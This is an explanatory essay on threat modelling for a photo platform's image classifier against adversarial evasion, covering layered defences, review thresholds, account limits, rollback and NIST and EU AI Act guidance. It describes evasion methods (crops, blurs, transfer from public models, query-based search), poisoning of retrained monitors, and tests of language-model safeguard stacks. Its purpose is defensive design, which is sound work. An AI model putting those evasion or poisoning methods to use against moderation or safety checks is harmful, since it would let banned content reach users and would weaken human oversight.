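A threat model describes what an operator's expected attackers want, what they know and how often they can try. Researchers usually assume a skilled attacker who uses gradients. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for such attackers outside research by searching a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

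They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent human analysts the 9,174 it was unsure about. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Apruzzese and colleagues think the attackers are unlikely to have used gradients to make these changes, but concede they cannot prove it.

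The study's sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A gradient-based attack can make a classifier confident in the wrong answer, and the detector would have let such a page through without human review. The study is therefore good evidence that simple evasion is common and works, but weak evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare.

Known incidents elsewhere are similar. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service. The taxonomy also lists evasions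 of malware and email filters, but researchers carried those out as demonstrations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others, rather than new observations, to report that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network monitor.

An image filter probably needs more caution than a network monitor. Researchers have already got altered explicit images past two commercial nudity detectors using only public models, and other people could package that method as a tool. The platform therefore plans for four kinds of attacker:

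| Attacker | Aim | Likely method | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Post one banned photograph | Cropping, blurring, covering part of the image | A few |
| Spam group | Get clicks on a link from many posts | Simple edits, reused across many accounts | Thousands |
| Harasser | Publish one particular picture of a victim | Simple edits, perhaps a downloaded tool | Dozens |
| Skilled attacker | Find a reliable method, perhaps to sell it | Transfer from public models, search with queries | Hundreds or more |

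What an attacker gains from a success matters as much as the method. If a spam group earns $5 from each banned image it publishes and spends $0.50 on each attempt, mostly on a fresh account, it makes money whenever more than 10% of its attempts succeed. The platform can make spamming unprofitable by blocking more images, making accounts more expensive or reducing what a published image earns. These measures would not deter a harasser, who may care far more about one picture than about money, so against harassers the platform depends more on removing images quickly once somebody reports them.

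### The order of the layers and their responses

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's layered defence against spam. Before any classifier examines the content, the system checks whether a script is acting instead of a person, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's. Content classifiers deal with whatever remains. A separate step then chooses the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop automated programs) or wait. Blocked attackers usually cannot tell which layer caught them. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower limit on how fast it can act.

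The photograph platform can use a similar order:

| Layer | Job | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Upload limits | Stop scripts and mass-produced accounts | Show a CAPTCHA or refuse the upload |
| Fingerprint match | Recognise copies of images that reviewers have banned | Block |
| Adversarially trained classifier | Decide whether the image breaks the rules | Block if confident, send to a person if unsure |
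| Account check | Look at the account's age, its history and any links it posts | Pass the image to the detector |
| Detector | Compare the classifier's answers on the image and on smoothed copies | Publish with limits and send to a person |
| Daily monitoring | Look for drift and for runs of similar uploads | Log, and alert an engineer |

The detector only needs to examine images the classifier would publish, because an attacker gains nothing from a blocked image. The account check comes before the detector because it takes far less computation. A feature-squeezing detector classifies three extra copies of each image, which would mean about 3 million extra runs a day. If the account check clears 85% of legitimate uploads first, the detector needs only about 450,000.

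The response to a flag should depend on how often flags are right. If a share p of flagged images are attacks, blocking all of them blocks (1 − p)/p legitimate images for every attack stopped. Blocking on a fingerprint match that is right 99.9% of the time stops one legitimate image for every 999 banned ones, so automatic blocking is reasonable. If a detector's flags are right only 5% of the time, blocking stops 19 legitimate images for every banned one, so it makes sense only if publishing a banned image does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

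When the detector flags a photograph, limited publication is a useful compromise. The platform shows the photograph to the uploader's existing contacts but does not recommend it to anyone else or make its links clickable until a reviewer has seen it. This causes little trouble for most legitimate users and reduces the spammer's earnings.

The platform also needs a rule for when the review queue is full, since attackers can flood it with harmless images built to trigger the detector. If each account can have at most three images in the queue, filling all 2,000 places takes 667 accounts, or about $333 at $0.50 per account. Attackers could plausibly pay that, so images that reviewers have not reached should keep their limits instead of becoming fully public when the day ends.

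### Thresholds for 2,000 reviews a day

On this platform, a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the other 999,900 images, so only 0.9% of the images it flagged would be attacks. Staying within 2,000 reviews requires a false positive rate of at most about 0.19%.

Lowering a detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.19% reduces detection from 90% to about 76% if its scores for adversarial and other images follow equally wide bell curves. Splitting the 0.19% between two such detectors would catch about 91% of attacks if their misses were independent, but only 69% if they missed the same attacks.

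A better arrangement is to run the account check before the detector. The check clears 85% of legitimate uploads, but it also mistakenly clears 10% of attacks. The detector then examines far fewer legitimate images, so it can keep its looser 1% threshold.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Attacks flagged, out of 100 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector at a 1% false positive rate | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
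| Detector at 0.19% | 1,900 | 76 | 3.8% |
| Two detectors that share the 0.19% | 1,900 | 69 to 91 | 3.5% to 4.6% |
| Account check, then detector at 1% | 1,500 | 81 | 5.1% |

The last row assumes that the two layers' mistakes are unrelated. If the people whose photographs confuse the detector also tend to have new accounts, there will be more false alarms. The operator should therefore measure the combined false positive rate on real traffic.

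Using the account check leaves 419 reviews a day unused. Loosening the detector's threshold to use them would catch only one or two more attacks. The spare reviews are more useful for photographs that users have reported, because users see some of the 19 attacks that every layer missed.

Even at 5.1%, only about one in 20 images that reviewers see will be a real attack, and some reviewers may start approving images out of habit. Their task is at least simpler than the detector's, because they only have to decide whether the photograph breaks the rules, not whether somebody has altered it. Rule violations are usually obvious.

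### Limits on accounts and tries

With 19 of 100 attempts succeeding, the spam group in the example earns $95 a day and spends $50. Doubling the price of a new account to $1, for instance by requiring a phone number, would turn its profit into a small loss. So would halving the earnings from each published image by disabling links from new accounts or removing reported images sooner.

Account limits also affect attackers who search for a working image by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the platform blocks half of an attacker's trial images and closes an account after five blocked uploads, 1,000 trials use up 100 accounts, which cost $50. That is too much to spend on one image worth $5, but worthwhile for an edit that works on hundreds of images.

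Some attackers need far fewer queries. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes an attack that defeated phishing-page detectors with only 30. At the same rate, that would take three accounts and $1.50. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants had to modify ten phishing pages so that they evaded all seven detectors but still looked the same. The four successful teams used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two security researchers, relied on their knowledge of web pages and made their last submission on the final day of the 42-day contest. The entrant with 608 queries worked alone and finished in 12 days. A query limit would have slowed the automated team most and hardly affected the experts.

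Per-account limits also depend on accounts being scarce. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla) describes attackers with full-time skilled staff, stolen accounts and access to global botnets, which are networks of infected computers. A stolen account may have years of ordinary history, so it could also get past the account check. If half the attacks came from such accounts and the check cleared them all, the platform would flag at most 45 of the 100 attacks.

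The platform can make these limits harder to avoid by counting other things that attackers reuse, such as devices, payment details and the websites their links lead to. Links are particularly useful because changing a photograph's pixels does not change where the link leads, and a spammer has to send people somewhere to earn money. Similar edits across accounts are another clue. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than calculating an adversarial input.

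Delaying decisions also slows an attacker's search. If decisions on new accounts' uploads take six hours on average, an attacker who needs each answer before choosing the next image takes over a week to make 30 tries and about 250 days to make 1,000. Using many accounts speeds up only the parts of the search that can run in parallel. Legitimate newcomers also have to wait, so the platform might delay only uploads from accounts that the check flags as suspicious.

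### Rollback and retraining

One morning, users report 40 banned photographs that share the same unusual texture, and the classifier has accepted all of them. The operator can respond in stages:

1. Within minutes, reviewers add the images' fingerprints to the banned list, which stops exact and near copies.
2. Within an hour, engineers hold uploads from new accounts until the detector or a reviewer has cleared them.
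3. Within a day, they search the past week's uploads for the same texture and remove what they find.
4. Over the following days, they retrain the classifier with correctly labelled examples, attack it again and release it gradually.

A gradual release might send 5% of uploads, or 50,000 images a day, to the new model. If the old model blocks 0.5% of uploads, the new one should block about 250. If it blocks 300, the difference is about three standard errors, and the engineers can return to the old model the same day. A gradual release therefore reveals excessive blocking quickly. It shows almost nothing about robustness, because only about five of the 50,000 images will be attacks, so the operator has to test the new model against attacks before release.

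Returning to the old model can also reopen the weakness that the new one fixed. The fingerprint list and the rules for new accounts should therefore sit outside the model, so that they apply whichever version is running. The operator should keep the old thresholds with the old model, because a threshold that suits one model may flag far too many images on another.

Reviewers in the example confirm 81 attacks a day, or about 2,400 a month, which are useful as training examples. They don't include the 19 a day that get through unless somebody reports them, so retraining on reviewers' decisions alone would mostly improve the classifier on the kinds of attack the detector already catches. Retraining also carries a risk of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of industrial plants, where operators retrain monitors on live data as the equipment ages. An attacker who imitates a faulty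 sensor during retraining can make a later attack look normal.

### Testing with layers removed

An operator can find out what each layer contributes by switching it off and repeating the attacks. The table gives the results for the example when reviewers check flagged images in random order and the platform publishes any they do not reach.

| Layers in use | Images flagged | Attacks that get through, out of 100 |
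|---|---|---|
| All | 1,581 | 19 |
| No fingerprint match | 1,581 | 19 |
| No detector | 0 | 100 |
| No account check | 10,089 | 82 |
| No account check, stricter detector | 1,976 | 24 |

The account check never identifies an attack itself, but removing it makes the system much worse. Without it, the detector flags five times as many images as the team can review, so reviewers see only about 18 of the 90 flagged attacks. The system then catches 63 fewer attacks a day, or five fewer if the operator resets the detector's threshold to suit the smaller system. The smaller figure is the fairer guide to whether the layer is worth keeping, and the larger one is the loss to expect if the check fails without anyone noticing.

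The fingerprint match seems useless in this test only because the test contains no repeated images. A test has to include the attacks that each layer is meant to stop, such as copies of banned photographs, simple crops and blurs, images built on public models, and attacks by people who know the whole system. The operator also has to create new adversarial inputs after each change. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked stacks of language-model safeguards as complete systems, several stacks did worse than expected from separate tests.

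Testing against attackers with full knowledge of the system shows how it could fail in the worst case, but testing against weaker attackers is also useful. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. An operator who reports the results of the two tests separately can keep a layer that stops crude spam without mistaking it for protection against experts.

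Tests have to continue after release. If attackers learn to evade the detector and its detection rate falls from 90% to 30%, the number of attacks getting through rises from 19 to 73 a day. The review queue shrinks by only 54 images, not much more than its ordinary daily variation of about 39. Confirmed attacks fall from 81 to 27, which might look as if attackers are giving up. The operator can tell evasion from a real drop in attacks by regularly submitting its own altered images through test accounts and removing them before the public sees them. With 200 such images a week, a detection rate of 81% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a fall to 27% would be obvious. The planted images also show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

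### Guidance from NIST and the EU

Vassilev and colleagues name only three types of defence against adversarial inputs that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. They say that building a model that both resists evasion and stays accurate is an open problem. For the photograph platform, smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies per image would require a billion classifications a day. Its guarantee would cover small pixel changes, but not the crops, blurs and stickers that most real attackers seem to use. Formal verification does not yet scale to large networks. Adversarial training is therefore the practical choice for the classifier itself.

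The NIST taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not recommend how much risk an operator should accept, so decisions such as the 2,000 reviews a day remain with the operator. The taxonomy supports testing against adaptive attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* adds that NIST sees a lack of reliable benchmarks for comparing defences, so an operator cannot simply choose the one with the highest score.

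The EU's AI Act goes further and makes some of these measures a legal duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The platform's rollback plan and its checks on retraining data are measures of this kind.

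Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not set a perturbation budget, a standard attack or a minimum robust accuracy. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks, and in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions that they hope technical standards can address. Until such standards exist, a developer's best evidence of compliance is probably a written threat model and the results of attacks on the whole system.

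These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the original Annex III date as 2 August 2026, which lawmakers postponed in an amendment that took effect in July 2026.

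The photograph platform may never come under Article 15. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement among its examples of Annex III areas, and does not mention content moderation. A bank that uses a classifier to judge loan applications would be covered. Legal 500 adds that high-risk systems in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that retrains its model every month would therefore need to establish whether retraining counts as such a change.
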